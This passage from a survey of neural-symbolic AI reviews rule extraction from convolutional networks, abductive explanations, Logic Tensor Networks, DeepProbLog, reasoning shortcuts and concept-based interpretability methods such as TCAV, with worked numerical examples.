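Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested whether hidden units really are beyond the reach of rules. They searched for an M-of-N rule to describe each unit in terms of the units that feed into it. They took those input values from the network itself, so that errors in one layer's rules could not affect the results for the next. For each unit, the method works as follows:

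1. Pick the cutoff on the unit's activity that gives the most information about the network's answer. The unit counts as true above it and false below.
2. Pick a cutoff for each input in the same way, but choose the one that is most informative about the unit. Negate inputs that have negative weights.
3. Rank the inputs by the size of their weights.
4. Try every rule of the form "at least M of the top N inputs are true", and keep the one with the lowest loss.

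Ranking makes the search manageable. A unit with 25 inputs has over 33 million possible sets of conditions, but only 325 rules of this form. A convolutional filter produces one unit for each position in the image, so Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested only the most informative unit for each filter.

The loss combines error and complexity:

L = E + βC

E is the share of test cases in which the rule and the unit disagree. C measures how many conditions the rule has when written out with "and" and "or". For example, "at least two of three" becomes three pairs, or six conditions. In general, an "at least M of N" rule has M times as many conditions as there are ways to choose M inputs from N. C is the logarithm of this number divided by the logarithm of the largest possible value, so it lies between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how much weight simplicity gets.

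Odense and d'Avila Garcez give three rules for a unit that takes a 5-by-5 patch of a clothing image as its input. The last three columns work out the loss of each rule for different values of β:

| Rule | Conditions written out | C | E | L, β = 0 | L, β = 0.1 | L, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 13 | 6,435 | 0.49 | 0.025 | **0.025** | 0.074 | 0.511 |
| 3 of 4 | 12 | 0.14 | 0.043 | 0.043 | **0.057** | 0.181 |
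| 1 of 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | **0.13** |

The middle rule is probably the best explanation, since it has 12 conditions instead of 6,435 and adds less than two percentage points of error.

The main experiments used networks for digits with two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 units and an output layer. The output layer was the easiest to describe with rules. With β at 0.1, the rules agreed with the output units 98.7% of the time for digits, 98.8% for clothing and 99.9% for faces. Some rules needed only 3 of the 128 units. Each output unit in the digit networks stands for one of ten digits, so a rule that always answered "off" would agree about 90% of the time. This makes the 98.7% less impressive than it looks, though it is still a large improvement.

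Rules extracted from the layer of 128 units had a higher error than those from the other layers, even with no penalty on complexity. Odense and d'Avila Garcez think this is because many inputs have little effect individually but a significant effect together. Towell and Shavlik's MofN could drop inputs with little individual effect because their combined effect was negligible in the small networks it was used on.

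How a network was built and trained also affected how well rules could describe it. For the same error, networks whose convolutional units used tanh, a function that levels off at both ends, had much simpler rules than networks whose units used ReLU, which has no upper limit. Training the early layers as an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input, made the 128-unit layer easier to describe, but in the detailed results no rules of any complexity accurately described the output layer above it. The paper's abstract still counts autoencoders among the successes.

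The search could have missed better rules because it relies on the ranking. To check this, Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared the search with CORELS, an algorithm that finds optimal rule lists, on small networks. CORELS was at most about three percentage points more accurate at similar complexity, but it ran out of memory on a network with 25 hidden units for the DNA promoter data.

They also created 1,000 digit images, all of which the network misclassified. Rules that replaced the output layer classified 376 of them correctly. This is useful for building a more robust classifier, but it also means that the rules failed to predict the network's answer on at least those 376 images.

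### Filters as conditions

In 2014 Zhou and colleagues found that some filters in networks trained to recognise scenes had become detectors for particular objects. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, used such filters as the conditions of rules. ERIC measures how strongly each filter in the last convolutional layer responds to an image as a whole, and counts the filter as true if the response exceeds its average over the training images. A decision-tree algorithm then finds rules that connect the filters to the network's answers. To name a filter, a person looks at the ten images that activate it most. One of the resulting rules is

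street ← crowd ∧ ¬grass

This would be a poor definition of a street in general, but the network had only ever seen streets, forest roads and desert roads.

Townsend and colleagues tested ERIC on ten combinations of three road scenes, with 25 to 36 rules for each. In the best case, the rules were 90.3% accurate and the network 94.7%. In the worst case, the figures were 69.6% and 90.9%. The best set of rules used 33 conditions from a layer of 512 filters, so it shows which filters are worth examining. When the researchers extracted rules from several layers and chained them together, accuracy fell and the program grew exponentially.

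Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, in *NeSyFOLD*, a 2023 workshop paper, replaced the decision tree with an algorithm that learns general rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly unless they are penguins". NeSyFOLD also names filters automatically, by comparing the regions where they respond with images in which people have marked every object. On indoor scenes, the two systems performed as follows:

| Number of scenes | ERIC fidelity | ERIC rules | NeSyFOLD fidelity | NeSyFOLD rules |
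|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 12 | 93% | 12 |
| 3 | 82% | 25 | 85% | 21 |
| 5 | 65% | 36 | 67% | 52 |
| 10 | 39% | 42 | 23% | 32 |

NeSyFOLD's rules are also shorter, with 49 conditions in total for three scenes compared with ERIC's 118. But fidelity fell sharply for both systems as the number of scenes grew. In a longer paper on NeSyFOLD, Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024) explain that more filters are needed to represent more classes, so reducing each filter to true or false loses more information.

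Two changes make the rules more compact. The first merges filters that respond to the same parts of an image, as *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024) does with a version called NeSyFOLD-G. In the workshop paper, grouping reduced the rules for two scenes from 12 to 7 without lowering fidelity, though fidelity for ten scenes was still only 33%. The second trains the network so that only a few filters respond strongly to each class. Sawant and Krejčí report that this often shrinks the rule set by more than 60% without lowering accuracy or fidelity.

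Padalkar and colleagues took a network trained on deserts, highways and lakes and added a handwritten rule that classifies a scene with sand and water as a beach. The rule recognised 690 of 1,000 beach photographs, although the network had never been trained to recognise beaches. This suggests that the filters named for sand and water do detect something like them. But the test included only beaches, so it didn't measure how often the rule would mistake a sandy lake shore for one.

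Vision transformers have no such filters and spread information across the whole network. NeSyViT, a later system that Sawant and Krejčí describe, replaces the transformer's final layer with a new one trained to produce a few values close to 0 or 1. The rules refer to those values, so they describe the modified network and leave the original layers below unexplained. Sawant and Krejčí caution that rules from either system usually approximate the boundary between a network's answers rather than describe its computation.

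### Explanations with a guarantee

Other researchers gave up on summarising the network and tried to prove something about one decision at a time. An abductive explanation is a set of inputs that guarantees the output. As long as those inputs keep their values, the output stays the same whatever happens to the rest, and no input can leave the set without breaking the guarantee. In symbols, a set S explains why classifier κ gives answer c for input v if

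for every x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = c

Abductive explanations can distinguish some functions that Shapley values can't, such as "x AND y" and "x OR y" for an older smoker, for whom both x and y are true. The explanation for AND contains both inputs, while for OR either input alone is sufficient.

*Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Paul, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a solver finds such a set. The solver starts with the actual value of every input and the constraint that the output be different, which together form a contradiction. It then removes the input values one by one. If the contradiction remains, that input was unnecessary; otherwise, the solver puts the value back.

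To explain why the binary number 000 is not greater than 101, we can look for the digits that guarantee it. If the digits are a, b, c and x, y, z, the first number is greater when 4a + 2b + c > 4x + 2y + z. If b and c can take any value, the left side is at most 3 and the right side is 5, so the inequality still fails. If a can also vary, the left side can reach 7, so we must keep a = 0. We can drop the values of y and z because x = 1 already makes the right side at least 4. The explanation is therefore a = 0 and x = 1.

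The explanation depends on the order of removal. If the solver tries removing a first, it succeeds, because 100 is still less than 101. It then ends up with b = 0, x = 1 and z = 1, which is also valid but longer. Finding the smallest explanation takes an additional search. For images, Paul and colleagues first remove dark pixels and those near the edge so that the remaining pixels look sensible.

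Each removal requires a proof about every possible value of the free inputs, and for neural networks such proofs can become exponentially harder as the network grows. Paul and colleagues therefore worked with systems in which a small network recognises individual images and a symbolic program reasons about the results. In one task, the system is given a 5-by-5 maze, identifies what is in each cell and computes the shortest path to a flag that avoids the ghosts. The explanation works backwards from the path length. A solver first determines which cells guarantee that length, and a network verifier called Marabou then finds the pixels that guarantee the network's classification of those cells.

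On average, the path length depended on 18% of the cells and the full explanation contained 16% of the pixels. This explanation took about eight minutes to compute. Using SHAP for the second step took one second but gave no guarantee. Paul and colleagues also trained conventional networks for the same tasks, but these were too large for Marabou to explain in a reasonable time. The hierarchical method requires the network to process each image independently.

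These proofs cover every possible input, but they describe only inputs and outputs. For yes-or-no inputs, the clinic's network and its surrogate have exactly the same abductive explanations, although one counts and the other compares. The maze explanation includes 16% of the pixels, which is more than 1,600 numbers. The part people can use, that certain ghosts block the way, comes from the symbolic program.

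### Cost or representation?

Available computing power limited CORELS, ERIC's multi-layer programs and Marabou. Faster computers would help all three, but they would not have fixed the rules for the 128-unit layer, which remained inaccurate however complex they were, or Wagner's trees for photographs, which hardly improved with size. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence that representation matters. It compares two versions of the same image network on artificial data, one fine-tuned on labelled examples. Both give the correct label over 94% of the time, but the paper's method identifies the correct rule in 93.7% of cases for the fine-tuned version and only 54.0% for the other.

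The two obstacles are connected. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents an algorithm that converts a network into a decision tree in polynomial time, so the running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem. It works if the network encodes the tree's intermediate steps linearly, so that a weighted sum of hidden units gives the result of each step. Such an encoding can be fully distributed, since a weighted sum can recover the value *a* from two units that carry *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Distributed representation is therefore an obstacle mainly to methods that treat each unit or filter as a symbol, as most of the methods described here do.

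Extraction can work very well when the network is simple. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) builds rules from abductive explanations of simplified networks that classify items by their links to others. On one dataset, 31 rules reached 99.9% fidelity, while an earlier method needed 153 rules to reach 69.7%. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) is thus too pessimistic when it claims that extraction after training always leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap". It instead trains networks whose units each correspond exactly to a logical formula, so they don't need to be approximated afterwards.

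## Training networks through logic, 2016 to 2026

From 2016 many neural-symbolic researchers again wrote rules first and used them to train a network, the reverse of rule extraction, which starts from a trained network. KBANN and CILP had put the rules into the weights, where training could overwrite them. The newer systems keep the rules outside the network and use them to calculate the error that training reduces.

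Ordinary logic is unsuitable for training networks because its statements are either true or false. Suppose a network is 40% sure that a patient smokes, and a rule counts anything under 50% as false. Raising the network's confidence to 41% doesn't change the rule's result, so the rule provides no gradient for adjusting the weights. Researchers needed a logic whose results change smoothly, and the two main candidates they found were degrees of truth and probabilities.

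### Logic Tensor Networks

*Logic Tensor Networks* (2016) introduced a language called Real Logic, in which every statement has a truth value between 0 and 1. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) developed it further in a longer paper, also called *Logic Tensor Networks*. Each object is a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or a patient's measurements. Each predicate, such as smoker(X), can be a neural network that takes those numbers and returns a truth value. The connectives are simple arithmetic:

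not a = 1 − a

a and b = ab

a or b = a + b − ab

if a then b = 1 − a + ab

When a and b are 0 or 1, these formulas give the same answers as classical logic. Suppose the networks give Ana 0.9 for over_60, 0.8 for smoker and 0.6 for high_risk. The truth value of the two conditions together is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the truth value of the rule that they imply high risk is 1 − 0.72 + 0.72 × 0.6 = 0.712.

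Training can now increase the rule's truth value in small steps. Raising high_risk by 0.01 adds 0.0072 to it, and lowering the truth value of the conditions by 0.01 adds 0.004. Gradient descent does both, so a network can satisfy a rule partly by assigning its conditions a lower truth value.

"For all" and "there exists" become kinds of average over the n examples in the data:

for all: 1 − ( (1/n) Σ (1 − aᵢ)ᵖ )^(1/p)

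there exists: ( (1/n) Σ aᵢᵖ )^(1/p)

The number p controls how strict "for all" is. If a rule has truth values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for three patients, "for all" gives 0.6 with p = 1, 0.46 with p = 2 and 0.19 with p = 10. As p grows, the result approaches the lowest value, 0.1. A low p suits rules with exceptions, such as "friends of smokers smoke".

Training then maximises a combined truth value for all the formulas. Labelled examples are also formulas, such as "crab 17 is blue". Badreddine and colleagues trained a network to identify the colour and sex of crabs from five measurements. Instead of negative examples, they gave it two rules: no crab is both blue and orange, and none is both male and female. Users can also query a trained network for the truth value of a formula it was not trained on. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks*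 (2026) applies the method to business processes such as loan applications.

### DeepProbLog

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) builds on ProbLog, a programming language in which facts have probabilities. In the paper's example, an earthquake has probability 0.2, a burglary has probability 0.1, and either one sets off a burglar alarm. Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.5, and if she hears it, she calls.

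A possible world settles every uncertain fact one way or the other. The probability of a query is the sum of the probabilities of all the worlds in which it holds. Mary calls in three worlds:

| World in which Mary hears the alarm | Probability |
|---|---|
| Earthquake, no burglary | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09 |
| Burglary, no earthquake | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04 |
| Both | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01 |
| **Total** | **0.14** |

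DeepProbLog lets a neural network supply some of the probabilities in a logic program. In its best-known test, the system receives two images of handwritten digits and must output the sum of the digits. The program contains one rule for addition and one statement that a network classifies each image as a digit from 0 to 9. During training, the system receives the correct sum for each pair of images but no labels for the individual digits.

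*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) works through a pair whose sum is 1. Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being 0 and 0.1 of being 1, and gives the second image 0.2 and 0.6. Either the first is 0 and the second is 1, or the other way round, so

P(sum is 1) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50

Training pushes this probability towards 1. The gradient for "the first image is 0" is 0.6, the number that multiplies its probability, while the gradient for "the first image is 1" is 0.2. For the second image, the gradients are 0.8 for "1" and 0.1 for "0". Backpropagation carries these gradients into the network's weights, so the network becomes more confident in the correct digits, although nobody has labelled them.

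The 2019 paper compares DeepProbLog with a convolutional network that predicts the sum directly:

| Training pairs | Convolutional network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

DeepProbLog has to learn only ten digits because the program supplies the arithmetic, while the other network has to learn the sums of a hundred digit combinations. Its results with 300 pairs varied widely between runs. With the same digit classifier, it also added two-digit numbers with 93.4% accuracy without further training.

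The main drawback is that exact calculation takes a lot of computation, because each extra digit multiplies the number of worlds by ten. DeepProbLog reduces the work by compiling the program into a reusable circuit of additions and multiplications, but compiling can still be slow. For a simplified poker game, compiling took 1.3 seconds per example, while running the network and the circuit took 0.05 seconds.

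### Truth values or probabilities?

Logic Tensor Networks reached similar accuracy on digit addition, but their truth values are harder to interpret. If a network is certain that two images show 4 and 5, DeepProbLog gives a probability of 1 that the digits add up to 9. Real Logic instead evaluates the statement that some pair of digits adds up to 9 and matches the images. Only one of the ten pairs that add up to 9 matches, so the truth value is 0.1 with p = 1 and about 0.68 with p = 6.

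Badreddine and colleagues got poor results when they set p = 2 from the start, because training favoured whichever digits scored highest at first. Raising p gradually from 1 to 6 worked best. Even so, about one run in five got stuck at the beginning, and the team reported the best 10 of 15 runs for each method.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, add that logically equivalent formulas can have different fuzzy truth values. If A has a value of 0.5, for example, "A and A" has 0.25. Probabilities avoid this problem.

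Semantic Loss adds a penalty during training when a network's outputs are unlikely to satisfy the rules. After training, the network runs without the rules, so it can break them on new inputs, whereas DeepProbLog gives any answer that breaks them a probability of zero. Abductive learning works backwards from the correct answer and needs no smooth version of logic. If the network classifies two images as 3 and 5 but the correct sum is 9, the method searches for the closest readings that fit, such as 4 and 5 or 3 and 6, and trains the network on one of them.

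### Kautz's types

In a 2020 lecture, the computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted neural-symbolic systems into six types. The boundaries are loose, but the examples show how widely the designs differ:

| Type | How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A network turns symbols into symbols without a separate reasoner | A language model working alone |
| 2 | A symbolic program calls a network for help | AlphaGo, which searches possible moves and uses networks to judge them |
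| 3 | A network turns raw data into symbols for a reasoner | DeepProbLog |
| 4 | Symbolic knowledge enters through the training examples | A network that learns calculus from problems solved by algebra software |
| 5 | Rules act as soft constraints on what the network learns | Logic Tensor Networks |
| 6 | A network calls a symbolic reasoner as part of its own work | A language model that uses a solver |

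Yang considers type 3 the most promising for explanation. One example is NLProlog, which builds a proof from readable steps but uses a network within each step to judge whether two phrases are similar. The system uses the symbols to compute its answer, so changing one changes whatever depends on it. Many post-hoc explanations lack this property, but an explanation based on the symbols is still true only if they mean what their names suggest.

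### Right answers from wrong symbols

Suppose a system sees two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and must say whether the digits differ. This is the XOR function. Training supplies only the correct answer for each pair. The network can learn to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0:

| Images | Correct answer | Network's reading | System's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | same | 1, 1 | same |
| 0, 1 | different | 1, 0 | different |
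| 1, 0 | different | 0, 1 | different |
| 1, 1 | same | 0, 0 | same |

The system always gives the right answer, but both digits in its explanation are always wrong. More training pairs would not help, because the swapped reading fits every possible pair.

The 2019 DeepProbLog paper describes a very similar case. Two networks had to classify two coins in a picture as heads or tails, but the only training labels were "same" and "different". Of 100 runs, 56 failed to solve the task, 11 found the intended solution and 33 found another solution that was just as consistent with the labels. In some of these, the networks swapped heads and tails, and in some they swapped coins. Adding heads-or-tails labels for one coin in ten examples raised the share of intended solutions to 92%.

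Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, showed that this is a general problem. They define a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that gets the best possible score on the training data but does not match the true concepts. They also showed how to count the shortcuts that always assign the same concepts to the same case.

A system that receives three bits and must determine whether the number of 1s is odd has eight possible inputs. For each input, four combinations of bits lead to the correct answer. If the network can assign any combination to any input, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 ways to always answer correctly, and only one of them identifies every bit correctly.

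Marconato and colleagues trained models on this task and on digit addition, using every possible combination of bits or digits. For each method, they collected 30 models with nearly perfect scores and measured how many had learned a shortcut:

| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sum of two digits | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |

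These figures are for networks that process all the inputs together. When the researchers made the networks process each input separately, the frequency fell to 0% on both tasks. In the addition task, if the same network handles both images, it must read a pair of 4s the same way, and the two readings must add up to 8, so it must read each as 4. The same argument applies to every digit. DeepProbLog's original experiment already applied one network to each image separately, so its success did not reveal the problem.

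Separate processing does not always solve the problem. It works with three bits if the same network reads each one, because swapping 0 and 1 turns an odd number of 1s into an even number and so gives wrong answers. With two bits, the swap still gives right answers, as the XOR example shows.

### Remedies and their limits

Shortcuts are easier to learn when some digit combinations are missing from the data. In another test, Marconato and colleagues used only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. Since 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 are both 12, a network can read 4 as 5 and 8 as 7 if it adjusts the other digits to match. All the networks processed the images separately, but this no longer prevented shortcuts.

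The researchers tried three remedies. Reconstruction requires the network to keep enough information to redraw the image, an entropy penalty encourages it to use all the digits equally often, and concept labels give it the correct digit for some images. The table shows how well the models identified the digits, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases:

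| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy penalty and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without a remedy, the scores for the sums were between 85 and 99, so a user who checked only the answers would have had little reason to suspect a problem. No single remedy was enough. Marconato and Teso (2023) had already discussed the limits of reconstruction and concept labels in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*. Reconstruction can't help in the XOR example, because a network that swaps 0 and 1 keeps all the information it needs to redraw them. An entropy penalty can't help either if both digits are equally common, but a single labelled digit would rule out the swap.

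Adding a second training task raised models' digit scores from about 0, when they predicted only the sum of two digits, to between 98 and 100, when they predicted both the sum and the product. The sum and product together determine the two digits except for their order. But someone has to find a second task that uses the same concepts, which may be impractical outside arithmetic.

Shortcuts also appeared in a more realistic test. DeepProbLog had to identify 21 concepts in real driving scenes, such as whether the road was clear, and choose among four actions. It scored 71.4 for the actions but only 39.4 for the concepts. Training with concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. A developer who chose between the two models by action score would pick the one with less accurate explanations.

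Formal verification is also affected, because a proof that a car always stops when its "pedestrian" symbol is on does little to show that the car is safe if the symbol does not detect pedestrians.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. If exchanging two concepts leaves every constraint satisfied, the training data does not distinguish them. Designers can check for such symmetries before training a model. Other researchers try to make models represent the ambiguity. In the XOR example, an ensemble could contain some networks with the correct reading and some with the swapped one. They would give the same answers but read every digit differently, which would warn users not to trust the explanation. A single network that gave each digit a 50% chance of either reading, independently of the other digit,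 would not work because its answers would also be uncertain.

In their 2025 overview, Marconato and colleagues conclude that changing the neural-symbolic design is not enough to avoid shortcuts, and that finding effective remedies that don't need many concept labels is still an open problem. The usual argument for these systems was that they learn the symbols without such labels.

The evidence on both sides comes largely from small artificial tasks. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed papers from 2017 to 2024 and found that researchers often tailored such tasks to the method they were proposing. They considered these tasks unsuitable for comparing methods. One example is still enough to show that a shortcut exists, but showing that explanations are reliable requires much broader evidence.

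### Learning the rules as well

All these systems need someone to write the rules. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) presents a system that discovers rules itself. The paper points out that Logic Tensor Networks fill in missing truth values but do not discover rules.

*Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael, 2026) describes a method that learns the rules and the network together by imitating evolution. It starts with no rules and random weights. In each generation, it creates variants by adding or simplifying a rule, trains each variant's network, and keeps one that performs better. In 150 runs on 30 hidden sets of rules, median accuracy was close to 100%. The rules were short and did not build on one another, and the method needed much more computing than an ordinary network with similar accuracy. Thoma and colleagues describe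 the extra computing as a trade-off for readable rules.

Learning the rules does not ensure that the symbols have their intended meanings. Marconato and colleagues expected shortcuts to affect systems that learn their rules too, since these systems lack even a fixed set of constraints on the symbols.

### Symbols from foundation models

In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop training networks to produce symbols. A foundation model, a large model trained on very broad data, can already recognise digits, objects and family relationships. A user can prompt it for the symbols and pass them to a program. Stein and colleagues call this neuro-symbolic prompting.

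Prompting foundation models was compared with two systems that train networks through a program, Scallop and ISED. Training was 11 percentage points more accurate at adding five handwritten digits, 25 points at evaluating handwritten formulas and 31 points at identifying plants from their leaves. Prompting was 15 points more accurate on questions about pictures of simple objects and 39 points on family relationships described in text. The foundation models were from 2025 or earlier, and larger ones generally did better, so current models would probably narrow some of the gaps.

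The leaf task shows why accuracy can be misleading. A program identifies a plant from its leaf's edge, shape and texture. For one photograph, the foundation model Gemini described the edge as smooth, and the program named the wrong plant. Scallop's network described the edge as finely serrated, which led to the right plant, although the serration was hard to see in the picture. Stein and colleagues asked people to judge cases where Scallop identified the plant correctly and Gemini did not. A majority disagreed with Scallop's description of the edge in 59% of these cases and of the shape in 60%. The judges could not agree with one another about texture.

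Stein and colleagues call this symbol hallucination. The term covers both reasoning shortcuts and cases where the program is faulty and only a false symbol leads to the right answer. When only the trained system was right, its symbols were correct 16% of the time for leaves, 14% for pictures of objects and never for family relationships. These cases are unusually difficult by design, so the figures do not measure how often the trained networks' symbols are wrong overall, but they show that much of the advantage in accuracy came from symbols that would be false as explanations.

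A foundation model is more likely to use words in their ordinary sense because it learned them from many sources rather than from one program's answers. But it produces the symbols by an opaque process, and they can still be wrong. Stein and colleagues also accept that specialised fields may lack suitable data and that small devices may need smaller models. They see the main remaining problem as deciding which symbols and which program a task needs.

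### Solvers and proof checkers

Language models can write the program too. Stein and colleagues describe SatLM, which translates a problem into constraints and gives them to a solver, and another system that turns planning problems into optimisation problems. Thoma and colleagues mention AlphaGeometry, which combines a language model with a symbolic reasoning engine and nearly matched human gold medallists on geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

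Readers can inspect the solver's part of such an answer, but the model may have mistranslated the problem. If the model writes "at least three" where the problem has "at most three", the solver will correctly answer a different question. As with reasoning shortcuts, the weak point is the link between the symbols and their intended meanings. The risk is smaller in mathematics when the statement to be proved is short and experts can read it, however long the proof is.

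A language model can also write a proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. Lean checks every step, so accepting the result does not require trusting the model. A proof that passes establishes that the theorem is true, but it does not record how the model found it. Lean accepts any valid derivation, whatever process produced it, so the proof does not show why the model tried certain ideas and abandoned others. To find that out, researchers would have to study the network itself.

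## Human concepts as a link between the two fields, 2017 to 2026

A saliency map scores pixels, which have no names. A neural-symbolic system uses named symbols, but its designer has to choose them before training. From 2017, several groups tried to close the gap between pixels and symbols by working with concepts, meaning properties that people can name, such as "striped" or "bone spur". Researchers in both fields count the resulting methods as their own. In explainable AI, concepts replace pixels with words that users already know, and in neural-symbolic integration, they supply the predicates that rules need. Every such method depends on a match between the concept and something inside the network. Some methods look for this match in a network that is already trained, while others train the network to have it.

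### Concepts as directions

TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, searches a finished network. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the user define a concept by collecting examples, such as photographs of striped things. The method then works as follows:

1. Run the examples and some random images through the network, and record the activations (the outputs of the units) in one layer.
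2. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations.
3. Take the vector v at right angles to the classifier's boundary. It points towards "striped".
4. For each picture of a class, such as zebras, calculate how fast the class score h changes as the activations move along v.

The rate of change is

S = ∇h · v

where ∇h contains the gradient of the score for each unit in the layer. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S is positive.

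Suppose the layer has two units and the direction for stripes is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradients for four zebra pictures are (3, 1), (1, 2), (2, −1) and (1, −2), the values of S are 2.6, 2.2, 0.4 and −1.0. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score depends only on the sign of each value, so 0.4 counts as much as 2.6.

Even a random set of images produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and discard the concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed a high score for "dotted" in zebras. The concepts that passed included red for fire engines and stripes for zebras, but also "female" for aprons.

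Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV against a known answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions of varying reliability, then removed the captions to find out which networks had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely followed the results. Fifty people shown saliency maps instead could tell whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

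TCAV assumes that the network represents a concept along a single direction, which can combine many units. But the direction also reflects whatever else the examples have in common. When Kim and colleagues fitted a direction for "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the pictures of pinstripes ranked highest.

### Questioning a network in logic

In *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding*, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021) turned TCAV's linear classifiers into logical predicates. In their version of Logic Tensor Networks, the stripe classifier's output becomes stripe(x), and the image network's zebra output becomes zebra(x). This lets a user query a network trained without any logic.

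They questioned GoogLeNet, an image network trained on ImageNet, using 150 images of each concept and as many counterexamples. One formula concerned equids, the horse family:

for all x: equid(x) ∧ stripe(x) → zebra(x)

Its truth value was 0.98 across 3,000 images. TCAV would give each concept its own score, while this formula describes how two concepts combine.

The network also classified a quagga, an extinct animal with brown stripes, as a zebra. A user who wants to keep the two apart can add a rule and retrain the network to satisfy it:

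for all x: equid(x) ∧ stripe(x) ∧ ¬black_and_white(x) → ¬zebra(x)

After five rounds of retraining, the rule's truth value had risen from 0.09 to 0.94, and the network had changed its answer for the quagga picture, giving "zebra" a truth value of 0.08. "Equid and striped" still had a truth value of 0.97 for this picture, so the network had kept both concepts, and retraining had not just made the rule's conditions less true.

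This completes the neural-symbolic cycle on a deep network, which the rule-extraction methods of the 1990s could not do. But the evidence is one illustration, and Wagner and d'Avila Garcez do not report whether retraining made the network worse at recognising other things. The value of 0.98 also does not show how the network recognises zebras. It might rely on their manes, while the classifiers for stripes and equids happen to respond to the same pictures. TCAV comes closer to testing this because it measures how the output changes when the activations shift.

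In a later thesis, Wagner extended the querying to transformers and used the same kind of retraining to make models fairer. The retrained models were more accurate than those of another constraint-based method while remaining fair by two common measures.

### A formula for each neuron

Network Dissection, a 2017 method by David Bau and colleagues, starts from a neuron and looks for a concept. Much as NeSyFOLD names its filters, it finds the human label that best overlaps the places where the neuron is most active. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended the search from single labels to formulas with AND, OR and NOT. The score is intersection over union:

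IoU = (places where the neuron fires and the formula holds) / (places where at least one of these is true)

Suppose a neuron fires at places 1 to 4 of an image. The label "field" covers places 1, 2, 3 and 5, so its IoU is 3/5. "Grass" covers 1 and 2 and "sand" covers 3 and 4, so each has an IoU of 1/2. A search that kept only the best label would extend "field" to "field OR sand", which scores 4/5, and miss "grass OR sand", which scores 1. Mu and Andreas reduce this risk by keeping the ten best formulas at each step, but it remains substantial. The algorithm in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) always finds the best formula of the permitted form, and when concepts overlapped, it beat 10 to 40% of the formulas from the usual search.

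In a scene-recognition network, formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. Network Dissection had labelled one neuron "bullring", but the longer formula showed that it responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% fired for at least some unrelated things.

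These scores are still low. If a neuron and a formula each cover 100 places, an IoU of 0.099 means they share only 18.

A neuron that is easy to interpret does not necessarily help a network make correct predictions. In the scene network, the better a formula described a neuron, the more accurate the network tended to be when that neuron was active (a correlation of 0.31). In a network that judged whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60, meaning accuracy tended to be lower when the better-described neurons were active. The formulas showed that this network used crude shortcuts, such as answering "contradiction" when "man" appears in the first sentence but not in the second.

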